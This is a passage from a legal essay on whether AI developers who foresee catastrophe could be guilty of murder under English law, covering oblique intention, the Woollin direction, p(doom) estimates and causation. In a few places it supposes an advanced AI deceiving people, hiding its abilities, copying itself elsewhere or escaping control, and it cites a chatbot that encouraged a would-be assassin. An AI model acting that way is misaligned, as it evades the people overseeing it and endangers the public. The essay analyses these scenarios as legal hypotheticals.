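Jurors might apply even an agreed figure differently. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) describe many studies in which both lawyers and laypeople differed widely over the meaning of "reasonable doubt", so one jury might convict where another would acquit on much the same facts. "Virtual certainty" is a narrower phrase, but one juror may still think it begins at 95% and another at 99.9%.

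The table compares six possible estimates with the tests that English judges have used or proposed. Each estimate is what a developer believes, unconditionally, about the result of his own work. The answers are based on the ordinary meaning of the words. The answers for Smith also assume that a reasonable person would make the same estimate.

| Developer's estimate | "Serious risk" (Lord Hailsham, Hyam, 1974) | "Likely" (Smith, 1960) | "Highly probable" (trial judge, Hyam) | "Little short of overwhelming" (Moloney, 1985) | Virtual certainty (Nedrick, 1986; Woollin, 1998) |
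|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| 25% | Yes | Probably not | No | No | No |
| 50% | Yes | Arguable | No | No | No |
| 85% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No |
| 95% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Probably not |
| 99.9% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most leaders of frontier companies who have given figures fall in the first two rows. Most of them would therefore have been outside murder even under the older, looser law, unless a court had followed Lord Hailsham. His test would have covered all these leaders unless they had a lawful excuse. Lord Bridge thought the same test might make a bad driver guilty of murder.

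The rise in the threshold makes the most difference for a person who believes catastrophe is 85% likely. That person foresees catastrophe as highly probable, which was enough to convict Mrs Hyam but would not be enough now.

The answer at 95% is less secure. A 95% chance is most naturally called a "very high probability", the phrase the Judicial College tells judges to avoid. A passenger would not call his arrival in Manchester a certainty if one flight in twenty on that route landed somewhere else. Still, a jury that heard a developer say he was 95% sure his work would kill everyone might be unwilling to distinguish that from certainty.

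### "Barring some unforeseen intervention"

Under the direction, a result can be virtually certain even though something unforeseen might prevent it. Otherwise almost nothing would qualify, since a man who pushes someone off a cliff could always point out that a parachutist might have caught the victim on the way down.

A critic of the AI companies might try to use these words to close the gap between 25% and virtual certainty. The critic would argue that superintelligence will kill everyone unless someone solves alignment or a government stops its development. Both would be interventions, and if they are left out, as the direction seems to permit, the catastrophe is virtually certain.

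The argument doesn't account for the word "unforeseen". A developer who counts on an alignment solution or expects governments to step in has foreseen these possibilities. He has already included them in his forecast, and they are the reason his estimate is 25% and not 99%. Under the direction, jurors must disregard only surprises, not the main thing the defendant expected to happen.

Suppose a man phones the firefighters, then lights a fire in a building next to their station. He may be stupid and reckless, but if he expects them to put it out in time, he does not believe that the people inside are virtually certain to die. The terrorist's position is similar, because he knows that the disposal squad is coming.

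In one respect the developer's case is stronger than either of these. "Intervention" suggests an outsider interrupting what the defendant has started, but alignment research at an AI company is part of the company's own project. A developer who relies on it is relying on the rest of his plan. He may lack good grounds for doing so, and Hubinger has said that there is no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. But even an unjustified hope affects what the developer foresees, if he really holds it.

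A harder case is a developer who believes that his system will almost certainly kill everyone but gives a last-minute breakthrough a 2% chance of preventing it. He has thought of the breakthrough, so it is not "unforeseen" if that word means "never crossed his mind". On that reading, the breakthrough counts in his favour, and he does not regard catastrophe as virtually certain.

On that reading, the man at the cliff would, strangely, escape a murder conviction just because he had happened to think of the parachutist. The reading also fits badly with the Manchester flight, where the chance of a diversion makes no difference even though any air passenger knows that planes are sometimes diverted. "Unforeseen" makes more sense as "not seriously expected". A remote chance of rescue then leaves the result virtually certain whether or not the defendant thought about it.

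The answer then depends on how remote the chance of rescue is, and the lack of a numerical threshold makes that hard to judge. A developer who sees a 15% chance of rescue should escape a finding of intent, but one who sees a 0.1% chance should not. At 2%, a jury could reasonably go either way. Jurors might consider whether he acted as though the hope were real, for instance by putting money and staff into the breakthrough or by making it easy for others to shut the system down. If he did nothing to bring the rescue about, they might doubt that he believed in it.

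In *Smith*, Lord Kilmuir objected that if the defendant's own foresight was decisive, a man could escape a murder conviction whenever the jury thought he might be telling the truth about not having considered the consequences. This is correct, and it has been the law since the Criminal Justice Act 1967. But the Act also requires jurors to decide what the defendant foresaw from all the evidence, which for a developer might include years of emails, so they need not take his word for it.

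Thoughtful people may also stay below virtual certainty because they doubt their own argument. Suppose a developer is convinced by an argument that, if sound, puts the chance of catastrophe at 99.9%. He allows a 10% chance that the argument contains a mistake, in which case he would put the risk at 20%. His overall estimate is then 0.9 × 99.9% plus 0.1 × 20%, or about 92%. To reach 99% overall, he would have to be nearly 99% sure that the argument is sound, which is a lot of confidence to have in any argument about a machine nobody has built.

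### Whether it was virtually certain in fact

The direction requires that the result was virtually certain in fact and that the defendant appreciated this. Lawyers often call the first requirement the objective limb and the second the subjective limb. The Court of Appeal repeated both in *R v MD* (2004), where it described the direction as a way of helping the prosecution to fill a gap in rare cases.

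In an ordinary murder trial the objective limb rarely needs much argument. A pathologist can say what happens when someone throws a three-month-old child onto a hard surface. But the people best placed to give evidence about AI have published very different estimates of the risk, and the defence could call dozens of distinguished witnesses who think catastrophe is unlikely. While that is true, it is hard to see how jurors could be sure that catastrophe was virtually certain.

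Disagreement does not prove that the result was uncertain, though. Engineers may argue over whether a bridge will stand when a hidden flaw has already made its collapse inevitable. If an AI system caused a disaster that left survivors, investigators might discover that its training method was bound to produce a system that would turn against people. The objective limb would then be much easier to prove than it is today.

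The fact that a disaster happened would not show that it was virtually certain beforehand, since an event with a 10% chance still happens one time in ten. Jurors would have to judge how likely the disaster was at the moment of the act, using the relevant facts about the system but not their knowledge of how things turned out. It isn't clear how many of those facts they should take into account. Almost anything that happened may look inevitable if they consider every detail of the system and its surroundings, but almost nothing about advanced AI will if they consider only what experts knew at the time.

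Some academic lawyers regard the objective limb as redundant. They argue that intention is a state of mind, and a mistake about the odds doesn't change what was in the defendant's mind. Suppose two people each blow up a building for the insurance money, each convinced that the caretaker inside will die. The first is right about his explosive, and his caretaker dies. The second has unknowingly bought a weak explosive with only a one in ten chance of killing the caretaker, but his caretaker dies too. Both made the same choice with the same belief, yet the direction allows a jury to find oblique intention only in the first case.

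In law, a person can directly intend a result they think is unlikely. The man who throws a brick at the bicycle intends to hit it even though he expects to miss. The law of attempts supports this. *Criminal Attempts* observes that a would-be killer who misses may have exactly the same state of mind as one who hits, and that the two differ in what happened afterwards.

The Law Commission's *Murder, Manslaughter and Infanticide* (2006) proposed a definition of intention without the objective limb, which requires that the result was in fact virtually certain. Under the proposal, a jury could find intention if the defendant "thought that the result was a virtually certain consequence" of what he did. Parliament has not enacted it, so the direction still includes both limbs.

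The limb has some use as a check on the evidence, because if a result was not in fact virtually certain, jurors have reason to doubt that the defendant thought it was. It also protects people who habitually expect the worst, who would otherwise be closer to being guilty of murder than calmer people who do the same things. But jurors can allow for both points when they decide what the defendant believed, without a separate requirement. The academic argument seems right about what intention is, though a court would have to apply the direction as it stands.

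If the limb is dropped, the dispute among experts is no longer a defence in itself. A developer who was convinced that his work would kill everyone could meet the test for foresight even if the true risk had been 5%. An optimistic colleague doing identical work would not, and neither would an optimist at another company whose system was far more dangerous. This is to be expected of a test of intention, which depends on what people believed they were bringing about, though it may seem perverse to anyone who wants the law to discourage dangerous projects.

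Dropping the objective limb would not change the result for developers who have published estimates. They put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or 25%, so they do not think it is virtually certain and do not satisfy the subjective limb, whatever the true danger.

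## Catastrophe that is certain only if the project succeeds

A developer's p(doom) usually combines a guess about whether anyone will build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, with a guess about what will happen if someone does. A developer who says 39% might think that his project will probably fail, but that if it succeeds it will almost certainly kill everyone. He doesn't regard the deaths as virtually certain, so the Woollin direction seems not to apply to him. Yet his main reason for thinking they may not happen is that he expects his own project to fail.

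### The bomb on the aircraft

A man insures some cargo, loads it onto a passenger plane and hides a bomb inside. He wants the insurance money and has nothing against the people on board, but he knows that if the bomb explodes in flight they will die.

Glanville Williams, one of the most influential academic writers on English criminal law, used this example in a 1965 book. The Law Commission borrowed it for a report on the Smith decision, and Lord Hailsham borrowed it from the Commission in his Hyam judgment. Hailsham thought the bomber was plainly guilty of murder, because the passengers' deaths were a moral certainty if the bomber carried out his intention. Although Hailsham was willing to uphold a murder conviction for knowingly taking a serious risk, he treated the bomber as having intended the deaths.

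His "if" makes little practical difference when the bomb is reliable. But in a December 2005 consultation paper, the Law Commission discussed a bomber who knows that bombs of his type fail half the time. He thinks the people on board have an even chance of surviving, so he does not foresee their deaths as virtually certain. The Law Commission observed that everyone still seems to agree that he should count as intending to kill the crew.

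The bomber differs from the driver in Lord Bridge's example, who overtakes in a narrow lane as a cyclist approaches. Even if the driver also thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will die, the cyclist will be unhurt if the overtaking goes as the driver wants. But everyone on the plane will die if the bomber's plan succeeds, and they will survive only if it fails because the bomb is a dud.

The bomber directly intends to blow up the plane, however unlikely his bomb is to work, just as the man who throws a brick at a bicycle intends to hit it even though he expects to miss. The bomber also knows that an explosion will kill people, and it would be strange to say that he intends the explosion but not the deaths because his detonator is unreliable.

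### "If he were to succeed"

The Law Commission's 1989 draft criminal code, which Parliament has never enacted, did not cover the man with the unreliable bomb. The code required him to be aware that the passengers would die "in the ordinary course of events", and he can't be aware of that if he thinks the bomb may well not go off.

J. C. Smith, a law professor who had led the team that drafted the code, pointed this out in 1990 in an article called "A Note on 'Intention'". According to the Law Commission, he said the team had known about the gap in an earlier version and that it was regrettable nobody had closed it. He also found a second fault, which was that the code could treat a person as intending a result the person was trying to prevent.

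The draft bill in the Law Commission's *Criminal law legislating the criminal code* (1993) dealt with both faults in one phrase. Under the bill, a person who has one result as his purpose also intends a second if he knows that the second would ordinarily follow "if he were to succeed" in causing the first. The bomber satisfies this formula regardless of how likely he is to succeed, because he knows that the deaths would follow if he destroyed the cargo.

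The formula might even cover a terrorist who gives a warning and expects a disposal squad to come. If he expects his bomb to explode while the officers are working on it, the explosion that achieves his aim would also kill them. But he does not satisfy the formula if he thinks the bomb may well destroy the building before they arrive, because he could then succeed without killing anyone.

In 1998 Smith pointed out that the new wording would not have covered Woollin, however sure he was that his son would be hurt. The wording required a purpose of causing some other result, and Woollin had none when he threw the child in anger. Smith suggested covering both results that the defendant knows will occur and results that he knows would occur if he succeeded. The Law Commission included both in one of the two models it put out for consultation in 2005.

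No English court appears to have adopted the formula for murder. In the House of Lords' decision in *Regina v. Woollin* (1998), Lord Steyn cited Smith's article, but only when comparing virtual certainty with the threshold in the draft code. He stated the test without the extra words, and the facts gave him no reason to consider them. In 2005 the Law Commission concluded that the existing law "does not appear to meet" the case of the unreliable bomb. It wanted Parliament to add the extra words if it put the Woollin direction into a statute.

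Parliament has not done so. According to Hansard (1998), Parliament's official record, the government issued a draft bill in February 1998 that drew largely on the 1993 proposals. The bill dealt with offences short of killing and never became law. As the legal journalist Rozenberg notes in *Murder, she wrote* (2026), Parliament has never defined murder in statute. The Law Commission itself left the extra words out of the definition it recommended in November 2006.

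The formula is therefore a proposal about what intention should mean. It has good academic support, but a court need not follow it. A judge trying a man with a half-reliable bomb would probably look hard for a way to let the jury convict him of murder, and Lord Hailsham's remarks would help. A judge would have less reason to stretch the law to convict a developer, whose purpose is not itself a crime.

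### The same p(doom), two different answers

Suppose a developer thinks he has a 40% chance of building superintelligence, and that if he does, it has a 97% chance of killing everyone. Suppose he also thinks that nothing terrible will happen if he fails. His overall p(doom) is 0.40 × 0.97, or about 39%.

The ordinary test considers only the overall chance of catastrophe, and 39% is far too low. The formula ignores the 40% chance that the project succeeds, just as it ignores the bomb's failure rate, so the question is whether a 97% chance of catastrophe given success amounts to virtual certainty. It may not, because the example of the flight to Manchester suggested a threshold above 99%. However, there is no official number, and a jury might accept slightly less.

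The table applies both tests to four developers. For now it assumes that each one's purpose is simply to build superintelligence.

| Chance of building it | Chance of catastrophe if built | Overall p(doom) | Ordinary test satisfied? | Formula satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 97% | 39% | No | Arguable |
| 97% | 40% | 39% | No | No |
| 10% | 99.9% | 10% | No | Yes |
| 95% | 97% | 92% | Probably not | Arguable |

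The developers in the first two rows would report the same p(doom), but the first expects to fail and thinks success would be fatal, while the second expects to succeed and thinks everyone will probably live. Only the first resembles the bomber. The developer in the third row would sound like one of the more relaxed people in the industry, but under the formula he has the clearest oblique intention of the four.

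A published p(doom) can still give a rough idea of how likely its author thinks catastrophe is if someone builds superintelligence. If catastrophe can come only from superintelligence, that figure is the overall estimate divided by the chance that someone builds it. A person whose overall estimate is 25% would reach 99% only if he thought superintelligence had about a one in four chance of being built. Amodei doesn't seem to have meant this, since he set his 25% against a 75% chance that AI's future goes well. He presumably didn't mean a 75% chance that nobody ever builds powerful AI.

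The formula also requires that the developer have a purpose he believes will bring catastrophe if he achieves it. An engineer who wants only to build a better coding assistant isn't trying to build superintelligence, even if he thinks his work may help others build it. He does not believe that everyone will die if he succeeds in building the assistant.

### Conditional warnings

The conditional percentages that people from leading AI companies have published, such as Irving's 50%, are well below 97%. None would satisfy the formula even if the person who gave the estimate were trying to build the system in question.

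Christiano gave a much starker warning in September 2026. If superintelligence arrives before alignment has improved, he wrote in a statement that Axios reported, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it." He had just joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee, so a critic could present the statement as an admission from inside a company that is trying to build superintelligence.

His next sentence is weaker, though: "If that happens then most people could die." He expects the loss of control, but he says only that the deaths could follow. If "expect" meant 90% and "could" meant 50%, for example, the chance of mass death would be 45%. Losing control of a machine is not in itself death or serious injury, so expecting that loss would not be enough on its own for murder.

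The warning also applies only to building superintelligence "without more robust alignment". Someone could fully accept it and refuse to build superintelligence until alignment improves. The warning would count heavily against a developer who believed it, thought the deaths were nearly certain to follow, and went ahead without the improvement.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much less hopeful. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they defend the claim in the title for superintelligence built with anything like present techniques and understanding. They argue that training selects for systems that pursue goals effectively but doesn't let developers specify those goals. A superintelligence would therefore almost certainly pursue something other than human welfare. It would take the resources people need to live, and people would be no more able to stop it than to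 beat the best chess program.

This is a conditional p(doom) close to 100%. A developer who accepted it and kept trying to build superintelligence by present methods would closely resemble the man with the unreliable bomb, even if he gave himself only a 5% chance of success. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop such projects everywhere, so they are not in that position. No leader of a frontier company has publicly endorsed their thesis and continued the work. Developers who have read the book and think it is wrong lack the belief that oblique intention requires, however good the book's arguments are.

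Such a developer also may not "know" that the deaths would follow. The Law Commission replaced "aware" with "knows" in the 1993 formula to make it clearer that recklessness was not enough. The bomber knows what happens to people when a plane blows up in mid-air. A developer persuaded by Yudkowsky and Soares has followed an argument about a kind of machine that has never existed, and he may be very confident without having that sort of knowledge. But if he has no serious doubt left, this seems a weak excuse, because he can't fairly treat a belief as settled when he acts and then call it speculation when asked what he intended.

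### Whether "safe" is part of the purpose

Most developers would object that they are trying to build safe superintelligence. The chance of catastrophe if they succeed is then close to zero, even for a developer who thinks any other kind of superintelligence would kill everyone. If the system killed people, the project would have failed, just as the overtaking driver would have failed if he hit the cyclist. The bomber can't give this answer, because he knows of no way to blow up the plane in flight without harming the passengers.

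The Law Commission's reasoning supports the developers here. The second fault Smith found in the 1989 code was that it could treat people as intending what they were trying to avoid. The Law Commission illustrated this with an example from a judge, Lord Goff. Fire traps a father in an attic with his two small daughters. The girls are too frightened to jump, so he throws one to the crowd below and jumps with the other in his arms. The girl he threw dies of her injuries.

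The father in Lord Goff's example thought serious injury to his daughter was likely, and the Law Commission considered how the law should treat him if he had thought it virtually certain. If his purpose was to get her out of the window, he would have known that succeeding would injure her badly, but if it was to save her life, he could succeed only if she survived. The Law Commission thought the second description was the common-sense one, and it had meant the 1993 formula to protect people like him.

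But if the father can include his daughter's survival in his purpose, the bomber could likewise say that he was trying to destroy the cargo without hurting anyone. If the court had to accept that description, his plan would succeed only if the passengers survived, so the formula would not cover their deaths. The test of intention would then be useless, because a defendant could avoid it by adding a few words to his plan.

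One way to limit such descriptions is to separate a purpose from the reasons for having it. In 2005 the Law Commission accepted that "purpose" could mean either the immediate result a person is trying to cause or his further motive, and said that only the immediate result should matter. For the bomber, the immediate result is the explosion and the motive is the insurance money. Once the bomb explodes, he has achieved his purpose, even if the insurer refuses to pay.

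On this view, it doesn't help a developer to say that he wants to cure diseases or keep ahead of a rival country. These may be good reasons for wanting superintelligence, but they don't change what he is trying to build. The Law Commission discussed a similar point from a Hong Kong drugs case, in which an undercover officer agreed to carry heroin through customs to expose a smuggling ring. His motive was admirable, but he still intended to export the heroin.

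Safety can fall on either side of this line. It is part of the immediate result if it is a feature of the product, like the brakes on a car, but it may be only a hope about what the product will do once it exists.

The difference should show in what the developer would do if he had to choose. Suppose his staff convince him before the final training run that the system will be superintelligent but uncontrollable. If he cancels the run, he was never trying to build uncontrollable superintelligence, but if he goes ahead, he was trying to build superintelligence and would merely have preferred a safe one.

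Few developers, if any, have faced that exact choice, so a jury would have to rely on weaker evidence. It could ask whether the developer had set conditions for stopping and kept to them when they became expensive, or whether his safety staff could block a training run. The jury could infer little from his job title. Hubinger works on alignment, which suggests that safety is central to his aims, but a colleague who works only on making models more capable may want a safe system just as sincerely, in the same way that a builder who leaves the wiring to an electrician still intends the house to have safe wiring.

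A critic could accept all this and still argue that the formula applies. Nobody can build safe superintelligence without building superintelligence, so even the most careful developer has the purpose of building it. If he thinks superintelligence has a 97% chance of killing everyone, the critic would say that the formula covers him even though he aims to build a safe one.

That is a fair reading of the words, but it would cover people who clearly do not intend to kill. Suppose a surgeon attempts a desperate operation to remove a tumour from a dying patient, believing that the removal kills the patient in 97% of such cases. On the critic's reading, if 97% is enough, she intends to kill the patient she is trying to save.

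To prevent results like this, the Law Commission's 2005 model included a proviso that a person would not intend a result that it was his "specific purpose to avoid". The Commission wanted this to be narrow, so that it would not cover good motives generally. The proviso would protect the surgeon and the father, because each acts to prevent the death they foresee. It would also protect an alignment researcher whose work is meant to stop AI from killing people.

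A developer who wants superintelligence for its benefits has a weaker claim to this protection. He may take many precautions, but he is not building it to prevent deaths from AI, and he could avoid causing them by not building it. The father had no such option, because both girls would have burned if he had done nothing. The developer would need to show that survival was part of his aim, and saying that he hoped for it would not be enough.

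### When a safe version seems out of reach

A person can try to do something very unlikely, but it makes little sense to say he is trying to do something he believes his methods cannot achieve. So the bomber's claim that he wanted to destroy the cargo "without hurting anyone" fails. He may sincerely wish for that outcome, but as far as he knows, nothing he is doing could bring it about.

The same is true of a developer who is convinced that present methods cannot produce a safe superintelligence but uses them to build a superintelligence anyway. He can't defend himself by saying he meant to build a safe one, because he believes any superintelligence he can build will kill people. He satisfies the formula for oblique intention even if he regrets the deaths.

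The developer with the 97% estimate thinks there is a 40% chance that he will build superintelligence and a 3% chance that it will be safe if he does. By his own estimates, he has a 1.2% chance of getting what he says he wants, and catastrophe is about 32 times as likely. He may still be telling the truth about his purpose, since people do attempt things that succeed one time in a hundred. But if he does little to improve the 3% chance, he is like a bomber who has heard that there are parachutes on board and hopes that everyone reaches one in time. The bomber would be pleased if they did, but their survival is not part of his purpose.

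Many developers who doubt present methods expect better ones to arrive before superintelligence does. Hubinger's statement that there is no plan "yet" for aligning superintelligence is compatible with that expectation. Suppose a developer thinks superintelligence has a 97% chance of killing everyone if he builds it with present methods, but only a 5% chance if better methods arrive in time, and he considers the two situations equally likely. His overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe if he builds it is then 0.5 × 97% plus 0.5 × 5%, or 51%. That is too low to satisfy the formula, even if his purpose were only to build superintelligence, whether or not it was safe. His estimate would be close to 97% only if he thought better methods were very unlikely to arrive in time.

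A developer's state of mind could change during the project. Courts consider what a defendant foresaw when he did the act that caused the death, and an AI project consists of many acts over several years. A developer might train one model honestly believing that better methods were coming, then prepare the run he expects to produce superintelligence, knowing that they had not come. If he started that run still thinking that present methods were almost certain to be fatal, he could no longer rely on future research to save everyone, and he could not rely much on the run failing. He would then be in the last row of the table, with an overall p(doom) of 92%, and the formula would hardly be needed to bring him close to intention.

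## Whether the catastrophe would result from this developer's actions

The Woollin direction concerns the results of the defendant's own actions, whereas a p(doom) usually covers AI built by anyone. A developer might start a training run that he believes will be fatal, only for a rival's system to kill everyone first. The deaths he predicted would then have happened, but nothing he built would have caused them.

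### Three probabilities

When a developer gives a 25% chance of catastrophe, he normally means his overall p(doom), the chance that some AI system causes one, whoever builds it. The chance that his own company's system causes it is usually smaller, and can be called the own-system risk. The effect of his taking part is the overall p(doom) minus what it would be if he had stayed out. This difference can be zero or negative.

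Suppose that three people each run a company with a 40% chance of being the first to build superintelligence, that only the first system matters, and that all three report a p(doom) of 25%.

| What the developer believes | Risk if his company is first | Risk if a rival is first | Overall p(doom) | Own-system risk | p(doom) if he had stayed out | Effect of taking part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
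| All the companies are equally dangerous | 25% | 25% | 25% | 10% | 25% | None |
| His company is safer than the rest | 10% | 35% | 25% | 4% | 35% | 10 points lower |
| His company is making everyone rush | 25% | 25% | 25% | 10% | 15% | 10 points higher |

The developer who thinks his company is safer gets his overall figure of 25% from 0.4 × 10% plus 0.6 × 35%. Without his company, a rival would be first and the risk would be 35%, so he believes he is protecting people. The developer in the last row thinks the others would have worked more slowly and carefully without him.

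The direction concerns the risk that the developer's own system will cause a catastrophe, which can't be higher than the overall p(doom). Amodei's 25% seems to cover AI from every company. If it does, he must think Anthropic is less than 25% likely to cause a catastrophe, unless he believes nobody else could cause one.

The gap between the overall risk and the risk from a developer's own system is widest for the most pessimistic people. Someone who is 99% sure that AI will kill everyone, but gives his own company a 40% chance of being first, puts the chance that his company's AI will do it at about 40%. To foresee the deaths as a virtually certain result of his own work, he would also have to be almost certain that his company will be first. The Law Commission's 1993 formula avoids this difficulty because it applies on the assumption that the defendant succeeds in what he is trying to do.

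An engineer at one of these companies works on the same system as the chief executive, so the risk that the system they work on causes a catastrophe is the same for both. But if the engineer resigned, the company might lose a few days, and the overall probability of catastrophe might change by a hundredth of a percentage point.

### What counts as causing a death

Jurors in a murder trial normally first ask whether the victim would have died but for the defendant's act. The act need not be the only or main cause of death. The judge who tried Benjamin Field for murder in 2019 told the jury that an act causes a death "if it is more than a minimal cause of it".

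But another person's choice can break the connection. The House of Lords explained the rule in Kennedy (No 2) in 2007. According to *Manslaughter; Causation* (2008), a man asked Kennedy for "a bit to make him sleep". Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and gave it to the man, who injected himself and died.

The House of Lords quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction because the man who died had made a free, deliberate and informed decision to inject the drug. Lord Bingham said that the criminal law generally assumes free will and treats informed adults of sound mind as responsible for their own choices. He allowed exceptions for children and people who are not fully responsible, and for cases of duress, deception and mistake. He also quoted Glanville Williams, who wrote that urging a person to act may make the act much more likely but does not cause it the way a stove causes a kettle to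 boil.

*Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026) shows how far the rule extends. Field had pretended to love a 69-year-old man, Peter Farquhar, and persuaded him to change his will. The jury found that Field then gave him something, intending to kill him. Farquhar died after drinking a large amount of strong whisky, with a sedative also in his body. The Court of Appeal quashed the murder conviction. Farquhar had known that he was drinking whisky, and Field's secret wish for him to die did not make the decision any less informed.

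The prosecution appealed to the Supreme Court, where the issues in *R v Field* (2026) included whether to reconsider *Kennedy*. Rhodes (2026) reported in *Benjamin Field* on 2 December that the prosecution had lost. Field now faces a retrial, at which the sedative may matter more. The Court of Appeal said that if Field had secretly given Farquhar the sedative, Farquhar would not have been fully informed about the whisky either, because he would not have known how dangerous it was.

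### A rival, a user or the AI itself

If a rival finishes first, its leaders have made their own decision to build the system despite the warnings. The slower developer may have provoked them into racing or published techniques that they used, but on the reasoning in Kennedy, he still did not cause the deaths. The same rule protects people who stopped years ago, such as Hinton. Today's systems rest partly on his research, but many informed decisions by other people separate that research from any future catastrophe.

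*R v Wallace* (2018) gives some support to the argument that a company in a race has no real choice. A woman threw acid over Mark van Dongen, leaving him paralysed and in constant pain, and Belgian doctors later lawfully ended his life at his request. The trial judge ruled that his request and the doctors' actions had broken the chain of causation, but the Court of Appeal disagreed and sent the murder charge to a jury. Academic lawyers have criticised that decision as a departure from *Kennedy*. Even if the decision is right, a company that is losing customers has far more options than a man in unbearable pain.

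The slower developer would be in a weaker legal position if he published a training method and concealed his knowledge that it produces systems that turn on their users. A rival who adopted the method would then be like a man who drinks whisky without knowing that it contains a sedative.

Some catastrophes might begin with a user, such as someone who asks a model for help making a lethal virus. If the user is sane and knows what he is doing, he is the killer, though the developer could still be guilty as an accessory. The Law Commission explains that an accessory must intend to encourage or assist the crime. In 2016 the Supreme Court held in Jogee that foreseeing what the other person might do is only evidence of that intention. A developer who merely expects that some customer may misuse his model does not intend to encourage or assist the crime.

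Not every user is fully responsible, though. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes Jaswant Singh Chail, a mentally ill man who set out with a crossbow to kill the Queen in 2021. When he told a companion chatbot that he was an assassin, it replied, "I'm impressed." The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. A developer cannot rely so easily on Kennedy where the user is too ill to make a free choice.

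In the scenario that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, the AI acts on its own and no human chooses to kill anyone. The AI may form plans, deceive people and understand exactly what it is doing, so in ordinary speech its act might well be called free, deliberate and informed. But Lord Bingham was talking about adults of sound mind, and Krook points out that the law treats AI as software or property, without legal personality or the capacity for a guilty mind. For this purpose an AI is closer to the boiling kettle than to the man with the syringe, so the developer's act would remain a cause of the deaths.

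Krook also thinks developers may escape responsibility because they cannot predict what learning machines will do. He draws on the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that this unpredictability creates a "responsibility gap". But unpredictability mainly affects what a developer foresees and does not stop him from causing the result.

An AI might also act through people. Krook describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents hire people for physical jobs. A courier who delivers a parcel for an AI without knowing what is inside has not made an informed choice, so the delivery does not break the chain of causation. It might do so if he knew that the parcel would kill people. A clumsy attempt to shut the system down would rarely relieve the developer of responsibility, just as a man who stabs someone usually remains responsible if the hospital then treats the wound badly.

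### "Someone else would have built it"

According to *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, an OpenAI researcher who recognises the danger might think that OpenAI would probably destroy the world even if he left, and that if OpenAI closed, Google would do it. Musk gave a similar reason in June 2025 for entering the race after years of warnings: "it's happening whether I do it or not". The supplement treats such reasoning as only part of the explanation, and gives more weight to optimism and to a culture that has become used to extreme risk.

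A developer may claim that the catastrophe would happen even if they quit. This may be true of a junior engineer, but it is less convincing from the head of a leading company, whose withdrawal might slow the other companies down or make it easier for governments to restrain them. A developer also has an obvious motive for believing the claim.

Even if another developer would have caused the catastrophe anyway, that does not generally defeat causation. A contract killer has no defence if he proves that someone else would have taken the job. Every killer only brings a death forward, and jurors have to consider the death that actually occurred. If a developer's system kills everyone in 2030, it doesn't matter to causation that a rival's system would have done so in 2031. Otherwise, five companies that were each ready to replace the others could destroy the world without any of them having caused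 it.

The individual engineer has a better argument, because the same system might have killed the same people on the same day without him. This could be true of almost everyone on a large team. Krook calls this the problem of "many hands". If jurors applied the "but for" question strictly to each person, they might find that nobody had caused the deaths.

A court would probably not let a chief executive who ordered a training run blame the engineer who typed the command, because the two were acting in concert. According to a passage by the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré that Lord Bingham quoted in Kennedy, a second person's free choice normally relieves the first of responsibility only if they are not acting in concert. Someone who designed the company's billing page, by contrast, has probably made no more than a minimal contribution. It is hard to say where the line falls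 between these cases, and Lord Bingham warned that causation is not "a single, unvarying concept".

Replaceability has more effect on what a developer foresees. Suppose he is sure that superintelligence will kill everyone, but thinks his own company has only a 5% chance of building it first. He is like a man who drops a match in a forest when a much larger fire is already approaching the village. The man knows that the village will burn, but he doesn't expect his match to be the cause. If he thinks his own fire will reach the village first, however, the larger fire doesn't excuse him.

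A developer may also believe he makes everyone safer by taking part. The developer in the table thinks he lowers the overall risk by ten percentage points, but he still sees a 4% chance that his own system will cause a catastrophe. If it does, he will have caused the deaths, even if taking part lowered the overall risk.

His belief would not necessarily rule out foresight either. Suppose he is certain to be first, and thinks that his system has a 99.9% chance of killing everyone while a rival's would be certain to. He honestly believes that he has improved humanity's chances by a tenth of a percentage point, but he also knows that deaths are virtually certain to result from his actions. His wish to keep less careful rivals from winning is a motive. It doesn't change what he foresees, though it may affect whether jurors go on to find intention.

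### Joining, training and releasing

An AI system is the product of thousands of acts, and a prosecutor would have to choose which of them to rely on. The unlawful act in Kennedy could also be described in several ways. LawTeacher's *R v Kennedy* reports that the House of Lords thought the prosecution's choice of description mattered little, as long as it was clear and everyone kept to it throughout the trial. The choice would matter much more in a developer's case, because what he foresees may change from one act to the next.

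Someone might join a company in 2026 and put its own-system risk at 10%. Three years later, with the company ahead of its rivals and alignment research having gone badly, he might put the risk at 40% when he approves the training run that he expects to produce superintelligence. His staff then test the finished model. If the results are reassuring, he may release it believing the risk is 2%. If they show that the model has been hiding its abilities and trying to copy itself elsewhere, he may think release is almost certain to be fatal.

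Joining an AI company is the weakest act on which to base a prosecution. A new employee doesn't know what systems his colleagues will build or what he will have to approve, and he can resign if the work becomes too dangerous. Even a very pessimistic recruit can hardly regard mass death as a virtually certain result of joining.

Approving a training run is a better act to choose. It has a date, it probably leaves a record of what the developer had read and been told, and he may have had the power to refuse. But he may reasonably see it as a decision to build something and then test it. If he is ready to delete a model that fails, he expects further decisions to be made after the run and before any deaths.

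A developer will usually have his clearest estimate of the chance of catastrophe, whether high or low, when he releases the system, after his earlier decisions have been made. But release isn't always the last chance to prevent disaster. A sufficiently capable system might escape while the company was still training it or using it internally. With no decision to release it, the prosecutor would have to rely on the training run or on a decision to give the system access to the internet.

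The developer might also understand the danger only after release. In 1983 the House of Lords upheld the arson conviction of a squatter named Miller, who fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and went to sleep in another room. It held that, having started the fire by accident, he had a duty to do something about it once he noticed. A developer who discovers that his system is almost certain to kill people, and who can still switch it off, may have a similar duty. If he leaves it running, a court could consider what he foresaw at that point, even if he was optimistic at release.

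### Attempted murder

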